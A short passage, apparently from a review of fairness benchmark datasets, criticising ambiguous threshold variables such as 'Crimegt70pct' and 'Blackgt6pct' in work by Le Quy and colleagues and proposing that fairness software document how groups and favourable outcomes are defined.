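| Claim | A resource for evaluating fairness methods | A caution that the data cannot show how police treat individuals |

The biggest problem is that the two names are ambiguous. "Crimegt70pct" could mean the 70th percentile or a scaled value of 0.7, the two cuts that Le Quy and colleagues appear to have confused. "Blackgt6pct" looks like a population share of 6%, but it could be a scaled value of 0.06, which is about 3% of residents. The paper says its settings follow earlier work where possible. That may explain why it uses these cuts, but it doesn't justify them.

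Readers can recover most of the missing details from the public code, which they cannot do for the groups that Liu and colleagues invented. But they would have to suspect a problem first. The software already returns a short description of the groups and the favourable outcome with every table, and its developers could add the rest of the checklist to that description.
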